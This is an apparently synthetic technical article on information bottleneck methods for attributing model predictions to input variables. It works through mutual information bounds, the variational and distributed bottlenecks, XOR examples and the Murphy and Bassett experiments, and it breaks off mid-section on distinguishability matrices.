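# Information bottleneck methods for showing which inputs a model relies on

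## Information, compression and attribution

An information bottleneck is a limit on how many bits of information about its input a model may use when it makes a prediction. Training under that limit favours the bits that help the prediction most and discards the rest. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) introduced the idea as a theory of relevant compression. In one of its examples, a transcript of speech has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than the recording, so someone who needs only the words can discard most of the sound.

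Machine-learning researchers later used the same technique to explain models. Suppose a credit model takes in fifty columns of data about an applicant, and every bit of information it uses from a column adds to its training loss. Training will then remove information that does little to improve the prediction, and the remaining bits indicate which columns the predictive information came from. The explanation is only as good as the count of these bits, and counting them is harder than it seems.

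### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Z whose values z have probabilities p(z), it is the average of −log p(z):

H(Z) = E[−log p(z)]

With base-2 logarithms, the unit of entropy is the bit. Each face of a fair coin has probability 1/2, and −log₂(1/2) = 1, so a toss has 1 bit of entropy. A toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

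Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Suppose a friend looks at the fair coin and reports the result. An honest friend conveys 1 bit. A friend who guesses without looking conveys 0 bits, and one who gets it wrong one time in ten conveys 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A friend who always lies also conveys 1 bit, since the listener can reverse the report. Mutual information measures how well a message distinguishes the outcomes, regardless of how it labels them. Processing the message further can lose information about the outcome but never add any, a rule known as the data processing inequality.

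### What an attribution claims

A neural network computes its prediction in layers, each of which produces new numbers from the previous ones. The numbers at an intermediate point form a representation, written U here. Training determines what information U retains. The part of the network that produces U is the encoder, and the part that turns U into a prediction is the decoder.

An attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to a prediction. For a photograph, the scores usually appear as a heat map. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat such maps as claims, which can be false, about which parts of the input matter more than others to the model's decision. They distinguish two properties that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached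 its decision. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Human approval measures plausibility, so it cannot serve as evidence of faithfulness.

Turning "accurately reflects" into something measurable takes further choices. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three established tests:

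- Sufficiency: keep only the parts that the attribution selects, and see whether the model's score for its prediction holds up.
- Comprehensiveness: delete those parts, and see whether the score falls.
- Infidelity: perturb the input, and compare the change in output that the attribution scores predict with the change that occurs.

The tests can conflict. Suppose a film review contains both "dreadful" and "boring", and either word is enough for a model to predict a negative verdict. An attribution that selects only "dreadful" passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the model can still predict the verdict from "boring" after "dreadful" is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so anyone who calls an attribution faithful needs to specify which test they mean. Jacovi and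 Goldberg add that an explanation is an approximation and will fail somewhere, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

### Built into training, or applied afterwards

Bottleneck methods, like other explanation methods, can be built into a model or applied after training. Built-in methods add a constraint before training that makes part of the computation open to inspection. Post-hoc methods probe a trained model from outside, without changing its weights.

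Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not assume a built-in explanation is faithful, and that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any other. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which many language models weight the words they process. Researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

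*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions, which help identify the advantage of building a bottleneck into a model. Agreement requires the attribution scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Validity requires those interventions to produce states that occurred in training or that training explicitly prepared the model for. A network trained with a noisy bottleneck is more likely to meet the validity condition because its training included that noise. A finished network may never have been trained with anything like the noise an analyst adds later, so its response could be an artefact of the strange input. Agreement still has to be tested empirically in both cases. A drawback of building in the bottleneck is that the explanation applies to the model trained under that constraint,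 which may not be the model already in use.

### The loss of the single bottleneck

The single bottleneck places one limit on the information that U carries about the whole input X. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, write the loss that training should minimise as

L = β I(U;X) − I(U;Y)

where Y is the output to predict. The term I(U;X) is the number of bits that the representation carries about the input, and the loss charges for it. I(U;Y) is the number of bits that the representation carries about the output, and the minus sign rewards it. The encoder computes U from X alone and has no access to Y, so U can be informative about Y only through what it retains of X. The bottleneck strength β sets the exchange rate: a bit about the input is worth keeping only if it brings at least β bits about the output.

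For example, let X be two independent fair coin flips, and let Y be a copy of the first. A representation that records both flips has a loss of 2β − 1, one that records only the first has a loss of β − 1, and one that records nothing has a loss of 0. For any β between 0 and 1, recording only the first flip gives the lowest loss, so minimizing the loss discards the flip that is irrelevant to Y.

As β approaches 0, the penalty on information about the input vanishes, and the representation may carry all of it, including the second coin. As β grows, the representation keeps only the most predictive information, until the best representation is pure noise. In the exact loss this happens at β = 1 at the latest, because by the data processing inequality U can never hold more bits about Y than about X, so the penalty is then at least as large as the gain in prediction. Values of β between these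 extremes give a family of models that use different amounts of information.

In their 1999 paper, Tishby and colleagues put the multiplier on the other term and minimised I(U;X) − β I(U;Y). Dividing their loss by β gives the form above with 1/β in place of β. The solutions are the same, but β has the opposite effect, so in their version β = 0 means total compression and a large β preserves fine detail. Both conventions are still used, and a reader comparing papers has to check which one each uses.

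The single bottleneck is limited as an attribution method because U may mix all parts of the input before compressing them, and the total number of bits then does not show which part they came from.

### Why the bits are hard to count

Both terms of the loss are mutual informations, which cannot be calculated directly from a dataset. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on how well they can be bounded from below. If a method uses N samples to produce a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence for every distribution, that bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. A million samples can therefore certify at most about 33 nats (47 bits), even if the true value is hundreds of bits.

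The reasoning resembles the birthday paradox. If N draws from a source contain no repeats, the source might have an astronomical number of values, or only a few times N², since N draws from that many values would probably contain no repeats either. A guaranteed lower bound on entropy must also hold for the smaller source, so it cannot exceed that source's entropy of about 2 ln N. The same limit applies to a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information, because any such bound is also a lower bound on entropy.

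The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not rule out estimators that make assumptions or come without guarantees. Abdelaleem (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, finds that neural estimators can be reliable when a few hidden dimensions account for the dependence between the variables. This is an advance, but an analyst has to know or assume that the condition holds. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested six estimators from three families on synthetic and image data and found "no universal winner", because each family outperformed the others in some settings.

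Ordinary neural networks add a more basic problem, which more data would not solve. Most are deterministic, so the same input always yields the same code. If the input is continuous, that code can preserve unlimited detail about it. Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that I(U;X) is then infinite for almost every choice of weights, given common activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh. With discrete inputs, I(U;X) is finite but no more helpful. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) discuss a network with 4,096 equally likely inputs in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. Its layers carry log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits about the input almost regardless of what the network has learned, because distinct inputs nearly always get distinct codes, however close together.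 Earlier researchers had obtained more interesting curves by rounding the activations into bins, but Goldfeld and colleagues show that those curves depended on the bin width.

Noise fixes this by setting a resolution. If the network adds random noise to its code, two inputs whose codes are much closer together than the spread of the noise become practically indistinguishable to everything downstream. The mutual information then roughly equals the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that the decoder can still tell apart, so "bits used" describes something about the network. The noise has to be part of the network's actual operation, because noise that exists only in the analyst's formula leaves the decoder with all the fine detail. A little noise need not reduce accuracy. In Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a deterministic network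 and a network with noise of standard deviation 0.05 in its hidden layers each misclassified about 50 validation images. At a standard deviation of 0.5, errors rose to about 2,200.

### The variational bound

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) showed how to train with the bottleneck loss without computing mutual information. They replaced each of the loss's two terms with a bound that a network can evaluate on ordinary batches of data.

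The construction starts with a noisy encoder, a network that outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each input x. The code is a random draw u = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε is standard normal noise. Because ε does not depend on the learned parameters, gradient descent can adjust μ and σ in the usual way, so the encoder learns how much noise to apply to each input.

The next step uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = E[log(p/q)] with the average taken under p. It measures how far a distribution p lies from a distribution q. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. Mutual information is an average of such divergences:

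I(U;X) = E[D(p(u|x) ‖ p(u))]

Here p(u|x) is the cloud of codes for one input, and p(u) is the blend of the clouds for all inputs. If every cloud looks like the blend, the code reveals nothing about which input produced it. The trouble lies in p(u), which requires an average over every possible input. Alemi and colleagues therefore substitute a fixed reference distribution r(u), normally a standard Gaussian. The substitution has an exact price:

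E[D(p(u|x) ‖ r(u))] = I(U;X) + D(p(u) ‖ r(u))

The left side is the average KL divergence. Since the last term cannot be negative, this average is an upper bound on I(U;X), and it equals I(U;X) only if the distribution of codes across all inputs matches the reference distribution. For a Gaussian code and a standard normal reference, the KL divergence for one input is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats for each dimension of the code, where μ and σ² are the code's mean and variance in that dimension.

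The prediction term needs a bound in the opposite direction. By definition I(U;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|U), and H(Y|U) depends on the true probabilities of each output given the code, which nobody has. A decoder network supplies its own estimate q(y|u). Its average surprise at the correct answers, E[−log q(y|u)], is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, and it can never fall below H(Y|U). Hence

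I(U;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log q(y|u)]

The entropy H(Y) belongs to the data and no choice of weights can change it, so training can ignore it. With both substitutions in place, the quantity to minimise is

E[−log q(y|u)] + β E[D(p(u|x) ‖ r(u))]

Apart from the constant H(Y), this is an upper bound on the true bottleneck loss for every encoder and decoder, so reducing it lowers the maximum value the true loss can take.

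### One fair bit at a reported cost of 1.20 bits

How loose the bound can be is easiest to see in a case small enough to calculate. Let X be a fair coin. The encoder maps heads to a Gaussian with mean +0.9 and variance 0.19, and tails to one with mean −0.9 and the same variance. The reference is the standard normal. Since 0.9² = 0.81, the KL cost for either face is

½(0.81 + 0.19 − 1 − ln 0.19) = −½ ln 0.19 ≈ 0.83 nats ≈ 1.20 bits

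A fair coin holds 1 bit, so no code can carry 1.20 bits about it. The true mutual information, computed by numerical integration, is about 0.92 bits, slightly under 1 because the two Gaussians overlap a little. The remaining quarter of a bit or so is the mismatch term D(p(u) ‖ r(u)). It arises because the mixture of the two Gaussians has two peaks, while the reference has only one, even though both have mean 0 and variance 1.

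The excess has no upper limit. With means of ±0.99 and a variance of 0.0199, the blend still has mean 0 and variance 1, but the information estimate rises to about 2.83 bits, even though the signal is still a single coin flip.

A small KL term is therefore much stronger evidence than a large one. An average near zero proves that the code carries almost no information about the input, but a high average can reflect either a lot of information or a code whose overall distribution differs from the prior, and telling these apart requires a tighter estimate of the information. In the MNIST experiments of Alemi and colleagues, the error rate rose sharply once β was large enough to push the KL term below about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), the information needed to tell ten digits apart. The code must then have carried less than 3.3 bits, because the KL term is an upper bound on the information. Their most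 accurate models had KL terms of 10 to 100 bits. The paper describes that range as the mutual information between image and code, but the plotted quantity is the KL term, and the mutual information could be well below it.

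## One bottleneck for the whole input or one for each variable

Even with an exact count of the bits, a single bottleneck can fail to show which inputs the model relies on. Its encoder can compute any function of the whole input before the penalty applies, so it can compute the prediction first and be penalized only for transmitting the result. In the credit model, if the fifty columns fully determine a yes-or-no decision, the shortest code that allows a perfect prediction is the decision itself, which takes at most one bit. That code doesn't show which columns led to the decision. Murphy and Bassett (2024) note this limitation in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*.

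### When the input determines the output

In *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) worked out the extent of this when Y is a function of X. This condition is common. Any training set in which each image occurs once, with one label, meets it, even if people would disagree about some of the labels.

Every possible code can be plotted as a point, with its information about the input, I(U;X), on the horizontal axis and its information about the output, I(U;Y), on the vertical axis. The trade-off curve shows the most information a code can hold about the output for each amount it holds about the input. By the data processing inequality, no code can hold more bits about Y than about X, and no code can hold more than H(Y) bits about Y. The curve therefore cannot rise above a 45-degree line that levels off at H(Y).

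A simple family of codes reaches this ceiling. The encoder computes Y, then sends it with probability α and otherwise sends a fixed default value. Such a code depends on X only through Y, so it carries as many bits about X as about Y, which puts it on the 45-degree line. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the code along the whole line, from zero bits to H(Y). These noisy copies of Y are all optimal for the number of bits they carry.

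This means that compression may not reveal structure as one might hope. Kolchinsky and colleagues use the example of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. As the limit tightens, a code that forgets the answer at random is optimal. A code that merges similar classes first, such as border collies with golden retrievers before either with teapots, may also be optimal, as the paper concedes, but the bottleneck loss gives no reason to prefer it.

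Varying β does not help either. For β between 0 and 1, the two ceilings imply that every code satisfies

β I(U;X) − I(U;Y) ≥ −(1 − β) I(U;Y) ≥ −(1 − β) H(Y)

and an exact copy of Y reaches the lower limit at every such β. Any other code that reaches it must have I(U;X) = I(U;Y) = H(Y), which means that it determines Y and carries nothing else about the input. So the best code is the answer, up to a change of labels, until β reaches 1. At β = 1 all the noisy copies tie, including the one that carries nothing.

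In the earlier example of two fair coins, if Y copies the first coin, the best code is one fair bit. If Y records whether the two coins differ, the best code is again one fair bit, which keeps the same amount of information about the coins and is best over the same range of β. The bit count therefore doesn't show that the first task needs only one coin while the second needs both.

Kolchinsky and colleagues propose penalising the square of I(U;X), which makes each β select a different point on the curve. This fixes the sweep over β but doesn't help with attribution, because noisy copies of the answer also lie at those points. A little randomness in the labels changes little, because if Y differs from a function of X by a small amount ε, the solutions for different β all lie within about −ε log ε of the same corner of the curve. With very noisy labels, different values of β can yield different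 codes, but the encoder still mixes the variables before it compresses them.

### One encoder per variable

The distributed information bottleneck puts the compression before the mixing. Each input variable X_i gets its own encoder, which sees only X_i and produces a code U_i with its own independent noise. A decoder then combines the codes to predict Y. Training minimises

L = β Σ I(U_i;X_i) − I(U_1,...,U_n;Y)

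where the sum runs over the input variables. In practice, the average KL cost of each code replaces its mutual information, as it does for the single bottleneck.

Each encoder can transform its variable in any way, and the decoder can combine the codes in any way. Murphy and Bassett stress in their paper on feature information that the method limits how much information the network receives about each variable, but not how complex the computation can be. An encoder can no longer compute an answer that depends on other variables, so it has to pass on whatever information the decoder will need. The separate terms of the sum measure how much information each encoder passes on.

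The loss comes from the CEO problem in information theory, which Berger, Zhang and Viswanathan introduced in 1996. A chief executive wants to know something that she cannot observe. Several agents observe it imperfectly, and each sends her a report of limited length without conferring with the others. *An Infeasibility Result for the Multiterminal Source-Coding Problem* defines the problem by two conditions: the agents' observations are independent of one another given the hidden quantity, and the executive cares only about that quantity, so she does not need to reconstruct what each agent saw. Estella Aguerri and Zaidi (2017), in *Distributed Information Bottleneck Method for Discrete and Gaussian Sources*, give a medical example in which several clinics run separate tests for one disease and a third party makes the diagnosis from their reports.

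They also showed that the CEO problem is the same as the distributed bottleneck when the executive answers with a probability for each possibility and her penalty is the cross-entropy. *Multiterminal Source Coding under Logarithmic Loss* (Courtade and Weissman, 2011) had already solved this version of the CEO problem, so its solution also applies to the distributed bottleneck.

Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, then put the scheme to a new use by treating the input variables of a single model as the agents. Nothing physical keeps these variables apart, and the analyst separates them only to see how many bits each one supplies.

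The theory only partly transfers, because the solved version of the CEO problem requires the observations to be independent given Y, and the inputs of a predictive model often violate this. For example, if Y records whether two coins differ, anyone who knows Y can work out one coin from the other. Without the assumption, the matching coding problem is a long-standing open one, according to *Distributed Variational Representation Learning* (Estella Aguerri and Zaidi, 2018). Training still works, but the resulting numbers no longer describe the best possible trade-off between report length and prediction.

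The loss also differs, because Estella Aguerri and Zaidi include an extra term for each encoder that rewards a code for predicting Y on its own. In effect, their loss penalizes encoder i for I(U_i;X_i) − I(U_i;Y), the bits that are not about the output, while Murphy and Bassett penalize every bit. Murphy and Bassett's simpler penalty suits attribution because it gives each variable one number with a plain meaning, but the optimality theorem was proved for Estella Aguerri and Zaidi's loss.

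### Why separate encoding never needs fewer bits

Write U for the whole set of codes (U_1,...,U_n). The bits that the distributed loss charges for and the bits that the codes jointly carry about the input satisfy an exact relation:

Σ I(U_i;X_i) = I(U;X) + [Σ H(U_i) − H(U)]

The term in square brackets is the total correlation of the codes, which measures how much they overlap. It is zero if the codes are independent of one another and positive otherwise.

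The proof relies on each encoder adding its own noise. Once the input is fixed, the codes are therefore independent, and H(U|X) equals Σ H(U_i|X_i). The joint information is then I(U;X) = H(U) − Σ H(U_i|X_i), while the sum of the separate informations is Σ H(U_i) − Σ H(U_i|X_i). The sum exceeds the joint information by Σ H(U_i) − H(U), which is the total correlation of the codes.

Separate encoding therefore never needs fewer bits than joint encoding for the same prediction. A joint encoder can always output the same codes as the separate encoders, which uses I(U;X) bits, at most the sum of the bits the separate encoders use. It may also find a code that uses fewer bits and that no set of separate encoders could produce.

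Separate encoders can use more bits in total than a single encoder would need, for two reasons. First, their codes can overlap. If two columns record the same coin flip and both encoders transmit it, the sum is 2 bits although the codes jointly hold only 1. (Training will tend to drop one of the copies, which creates a separate problem when someone reads the allocation.) Second, separate encoders cannot compute anything across variables, which can add many bits even when the codes do not overlap.

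The extra penalty for overlapping information comes from this particular loss, and separate coding in general can avoid it. In the CEO problem, the agents compress long runs of observations, and the executive can use one report to interpret another. If two thermometers nearly always agree, the second agent only needs to send enough to identify its reading among those the first report leaves plausible. In Courtade's statement of the theorem, the lower limit on the agents' total rate is therefore the joint information I(U;X), with nothing added for overlap. A network that encodes one example at a time, with a loss that penalizes each code separately, does not get this reduction.

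### The exclusive-or of two fair bits

Let X_1 and X_2 be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either bit alone gives no information about Y, but the two together determine it.

A single bottleneck can compare the two bits before compressing them, so it needs to send only 1 bit for full prediction. Separate encoders must send both bits in full, for a total of 2. The two codes are independent, so their total correlation is zero, and the whole extra bit is due to the encoders being unable to compare their inputs.

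Partially encoding the variables gives even less information about Y per bit encoded. Suppose each encoder sends its bit with probability p and a blank otherwise. Each code then carries p bits about its variable, for a total of 2p. The decoder can determine Y only when both bits arrive, which happens with probability p², so the codes carry p² bits about Y. The loss is 2βp − p².

| Chance of revealing each bit (p) | Bits paid for (2p) | Bits gained about Y (p²) | Loss at β = 0.3 | Loss at β = 0.6 |
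|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The loss is a downward-opening parabola in p, so its minimum is always at one end of p's range. Revealing nothing gives a loss of 0 and revealing everything gives 2β − 1, so revealing everything is better only when β is below 1/2. The single bottleneck would keep full prediction until β = 1.

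This result holds for any kind of noise, not just blanks. Suppose the decoder received X_2 itself. Learning Y would then be the same as learning X_1, and U_1 would be the only source of information about X_1. So the two codes together hold at most as many bits about Y as U_1 holds about X_1 and, by the same argument, at most as many as U_2 holds about X_2. If the codes hold T bits in total about their own inputs, they therefore hold at most T/2 bits about Y, and the loss is at least (β − 1/2)T. The best choice is T = 0 when β is above 1/2 and T = 2 when it is below.

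Gradient descent takes small steps downhill, so the shape of the loss matters for training. Suppose training starts with both bottlenecks closed, at β = 0.3. Revealing each bit with a small probability δ adds 0.6δ to the loss and subtracts only δ², so the loss rises. It keeps rising until p = 0.3 and falls below its starting value only when p exceeds 0.6. Training would stay where it began, and an analyst would conclude that neither variable matters, even though together they determine the output completely. Opening the bottlenecks one at a time also fails. If the bits get through with different probabilities p_1 and p_2, the loss is β(p_1 + p_2) − p_1p_2, and raising p_1 reduces it only if p_2 is already greater than β.

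Training should therefore start with the bottlenecks open. Murphy and Bassett begin with β close to zero, so that the network can learn the relationship before the penalty interferes, and then raise β gradually. This order has a milder, opposite risk. In the scheme with blanks, full revelation remains a local minimum until β = 1, so a network could in principle keep transmitting both bits well after dropping them would give a lower loss.

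### The Mona Lisa, split four ways

A picture is a convenient test case because it shows the whole relationship between input and output at once. Murphy and Bassett trained networks to predict the colour at each position in the *Mona Lisa*, reduced to 600 by 400 pixels. A position has no natural set of parts, so they could divide this input in different ways and compare the results.

They trained the network to use the code for a position to pick out the right colour from those of the 2,048 pixels in the training batch, which avoided sorting the colours into classes. After 10,000 steps with an almost open bottleneck, they raised β from one millionth to 3 over another 100,000 steps. To draw the information the network retained at a given β, they took 1,024 random colours from the painting and coloured every position with the one to which the network assigned the highest probability.

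With a single bottleneck for the whole input, the colours got worse as β rose, and the picture showed little else. The encoder can turn a position into its colour before it compresses anything, so the compression degrades the colour. This is the deterministic case again, because every position in the painting has exactly one colour, and the result looks much like noisy copies of the answer.

The three splits behaved differently from the single bottleneck and from one another:

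- With one encoder for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical, the picture broke up into rectangular blocks of colour that grew coarser. The network discarded the horizontal coordinate first, and the last approximation used only the vertical one.
- With six encoders, each receiving the position's projection onto a different axis, the network had far more than it needed, since any two axes fix a position. It ended up relying on two of the six, and the patches of colour became diamond-shaped.
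- With four encoders, each receiving the distance to one of four fixed points, the approximations had a different character again and simplified gradually as the network used less about the distances.

The six-axis split is useful evidence that redundant inputs do not break the method, since training found an efficient subset without any instruction to look for one. But the comparison as a whole is an illustration, because nobody knows the correct explanation of the *Mona Lisa*, and Murphy and Bassett judged by looking at the pictures that the splits give more insight than the single bottleneck.

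The experiment also shows how much the explanation depends on the analyst's choice of split. For the same painting, the natural summary is that vertical position matters more than horizontal position under the first split, and that two particular axes matter under the second. Murphy and Bassett list this freedom to choose the split as one of the method's limitations and say that the choice requires knowledge of the subject. The columns of a data table provide an obvious split, but someone chose those columns too, and a table that records height and weight will give a different allocation from one that records height and body mass index.

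### Seven black-and-white images

The same paper makes a more controlled comparison using images simple enough that the right answer is known in advance. Murphy and Bassett made seven two-colour patterns on a square, each with 1 bit of entropy in the colour. They trained both a single bottleneck and a distributed one, with separate encoders for the horizontal and vertical coordinates, on each pattern. The networks had the same layers and the same total code size (eight dimensions for the single code, or four for each coordinate), so capacity should not explain differences in the results.

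The single bottleneck produced nearly identical curves for all seven patterns. In each case the information in the code collapsed at β = 1, as expected from the deterministic argument. This measure doesn't distinguish a simple pattern that varies in one direction from the most intricate of the seven.

The distributed bottleneck separated most of them. In two of the patterns the colour depends only on the horizontal coordinate, and the KL cost of the vertical coordinate stayed at zero throughout. A checkerboard is a continuous version of exclusive-or. Its colour depends on whether the column and the row are odd or even, which is one bit for each coordinate, and neither bit is useful alone. Both coordinates dropped out together at β = 0.5, the value calculated for two fair bits. The scheme with blanks allows them to drop out later, but that did not happen here.

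On a checkerboard with warped boundaries, the network needed more information and stopped encoding the pattern at a smaller β. It did so in two stages, first keeping the rounded boundaries, which took many bits, and then switching to a crude version with straight edges at β of about 0.06. On the most complicated pattern, the network went through several such stages and used only the vertical coordinate in the last one.

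The distributed bottleneck gave the same result for the two patterns that depend only on the horizontal coordinate, even though the colour alternates more finely in one than in the other. The single bottleneck also gave this result for both. In each case, the encoder for the horizontal coordinate can work out the colour and send it as a single bit. The bit count therefore shows how much information from that coordinate the network used, but not how the encoder processed it. The single bottleneck has the same limitation for the whole input.

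A pattern with one colour on each side of a slanted straight line again shows how much the result depends on how the input is split into variables. Neither coordinate alone determines which side a point is on, so exact prediction needs fine detail about both. As β rose, the network stopped using the vertical coordinate and predicted a horizontal gradient. If one encoder had received the position measured at right angles to the line, a single bit would have been enough. A high information total can therefore mean that the relationship is complicated, or only that the chosen variables don't align with it.

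## Training the per-variable model and reading its allocation

The distributed loss requires a separate encoder for each input variable and leaves the rest of the network's design open. In their paper on feature information, Murphy and Bassett turned this loss into a training procedure for tabular data and tested it on six datasets, on subjects from wine ratings to deaths in intensive care. One training run produces a series of models, from one that can use almost everything in the table to one that uses nothing. The analyst then looks at how many bits each variable supplies at each stage and which of its values those bits distinguish.

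### One run, from open to closed

The procedure goes as follows:

1. Expand each numerical variable into several sine waves, so that a value z becomes the list sin(z), sin(2z), sin(4z), sin(8z). A categorical variable such as the season normally gets one column per category.
2. Encode each variable alone. A small network takes in one variable and outputs the means and standard deviations of a Gaussian cloud of codes, in eight dimensions for these datasets.
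3. Compute the KL cost of each variable's code against a standard normal reference, and add up the costs.
4. Draw one random code from each cloud and join the codes into a single long vector.
5. Feed that vector to a prediction network of any design. Add β times the summed KL cost to its prediction error, and adjust all the networks together by gradient descent.
6. Repeat with new batches of data, multiplying β by a constant factor slightly above 1 each time, until the codes carry no information.

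Murphy and Bassett added the sine waves because their encoders had trouble learning detailed functions of a single number. The sines make it easier for an encoder to treat nearby values differently, and they add no information because they depend only on that number.

In these runs β rose from 0.00002 to 2. On the bike-rental data this took 100,000 steps, so β grew tenfold every 20,000 steps. That run took a couple of minutes on one consumer graphics card. Training on a web-search dataset with 136 variables took about two hours.

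Training starts with the bottlenecks open because a variable that is shut off too early may never be used again, as in the exclusive-or example. The risk is greatest at the beginning, when the prediction network has random weights and no code improves its predictions much, but an encoder can lower the KL penalty immediately by adding noise.

β also has to rise slowly enough for the networks to adjust to each new value. In a later experiment on a logic circuit, Murphy and Bassett found that lengthening the run beyond about 50,000 steps did not change the allocation. They chose the run length separately for each tabular dataset.

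One change to the loss affects what β means. When the output is a number, such as a count of rented bikes, Murphy and Bassett replace the cross-entropy with the squared error:

L = (y − ŷ)² + β Σ D(p(u_i|x_i) ‖ r(u_i))

where ŷ is the prediction. β is then no longer an exchange rate between bits about the input and bits about the output. If someone records rentals in hundreds of bikes instead of single bikes, the squared error shrinks by a factor of 10,000, and the same β compresses far more strongly. The useful range of β therefore has to be found afresh for each problem, and a value of β from one dataset says little about another. The number of bits used is a better label for each model in the series.

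### A tighter count of the bits

The KL cost works as a training penalty but is a poor estimate of the information, as we saw with the fair-coin code, where it was 1.20 bits. In their 2024 paper on information decomposition, Murphy and Bassett train with the KL cost but use two other estimates to report the information. On average, one is a lower bound and the other is an upper bound, so the true value should lie between them.

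Both estimates use a batch of K inputs x_1, ..., x_K and one random code u_i for each. They average the following quantities over the batch:

- Lower estimate: log [ p(u_i|x_i) / ( (1/K) Σ_j p(u_i|x_j) ) ], where the sum runs over all K inputs.
- Upper estimate: log [ p(u_i|x_i) / ( (1/(K−1)) Σ_j p(u_i|x_j) ) ], where the sum leaves out j = i.

The numerator is the density of the code under the Gaussian that the encoder outputs for its input. The denominator approximates p(u), the mixture of the Gaussians for all inputs, by averaging the Gaussians in the batch. Including the input's own Gaussian biases the estimate downwards, because it makes the average too similar to that Gaussian, while leaving it out biases the estimate upwards. Neither estimate requires training another network, because a Gaussian's density has a known formula.

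The gap between the lower and upper estimates stays small when a code carries few bits. Suppose a code sorts a batch of 1,024 inputs into two equal groups, with identical clouds inside each group and no overlap between groups. The lower estimate is log₂(1024/512) = 1 bit, and the upper estimate is log₂(1023/511), or about 1.001 bits. With 64 groups of 16 inputs, the estimates are 6 bits and about 6.09 bits. If every input had a separate cloud, the lower estimate would stop at log₂ 1024 = 10 bits no matter how much information the code carried, and the upper estimate could be enormous because its denominator would be close to zero.

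So separate encoders help with measurement as well as attribution. A joint code for fifty columns could carry dozens of bits, far too many to estimate accurately with a batch of this size. Splitting the same information among the columns may leave only a bit or two in each code. Most codes in the 2024 experiments carried less than about two bits, and with batches of 1,024 averaged over eight draws, the gap between the estimates was about 0.01 bits. Murphy and Bassett also tested the estimates on artificial codes, using a separate calculation with 200,000 samples as the reference. They could still get a gap below 0.1 bits for codes that carried up to six bits.

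These estimates improve the measurement but do not change the training, which still uses the KL penalty. If a variable's code fits the reference distribution badly, this penalty is more than β for each bit the variable transmits. Training may therefore allocate somewhat too few bits to that variable, and counting the bits more accurately afterwards cannot correct this.

### How the bits divide among the variables

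The main plot shows prediction quality, measured as information about the output or as error, against the total number of bits each model uses from all the variables. Each point is one model in the run, and the models range from one that always makes the same best guess to an ordinary neural network with a little noise. A second set of curves shows the allocation, which is the number of bits used from each variable at each total.

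*Where is the information in data?* (Murphy and Bassett, 2024), an interactive tutorial, explains the plot with an imaginary telegraph system. A town wants to predict its own storms from reports from two neighbouring towns. Each neighbour has a storm half the time, independently of the other. A more expensive telegraph line is less noisy and carries more information. When both neighbours have storms, the town has a 90% chance of one too, and Town 1 is a slightly better guide than Town 2. If the town's budget covers 1 bit in total, the best split is about 0.7 bits from Town 1 and 0.3 bits from Town 2. A method that can only include or exclude a whole source would take the entire bit from Town 1.

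The plot shows the order in which the variables become worth using as the number of bits increases. If a variable's curve rises early and then flattens, the variable has a small amount of very useful information. Its finer details continue to help if the curve keeps rising. The total number of bits at which the error stops falling shows how much information from the input the network needs.

Each allocation describes only the model at that total. A 4-bit model and a 16-bit model can rely on different variables, so an analyst who reports that "the model relies mostly on the hour" has to say which model in the series they mean.

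### Which values the bits tell apart

A bit count doesn't show which distinctions the bits encode. One bit about the hour of the day could separate morning from afternoon, or night from day. Murphy (2025), in a shorter post also titled *Where is the information in data?*, explains that a model that receives only the morning-or-afternoon bit can distinguish 8 a.m. from 8 p.m., but not 7 p.m. from 8 p.m. If nothing else about the input changes, the model has to make the same prediction for every hour of the afternoon.

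The distinguishability matrix displays these distinctions. It has a row and a column for each value of the variable, and each cell compares the clouds of codes for two values. The comparison uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions p and q:

BC(p,q) = ∫ √(p(u) q(u)) du

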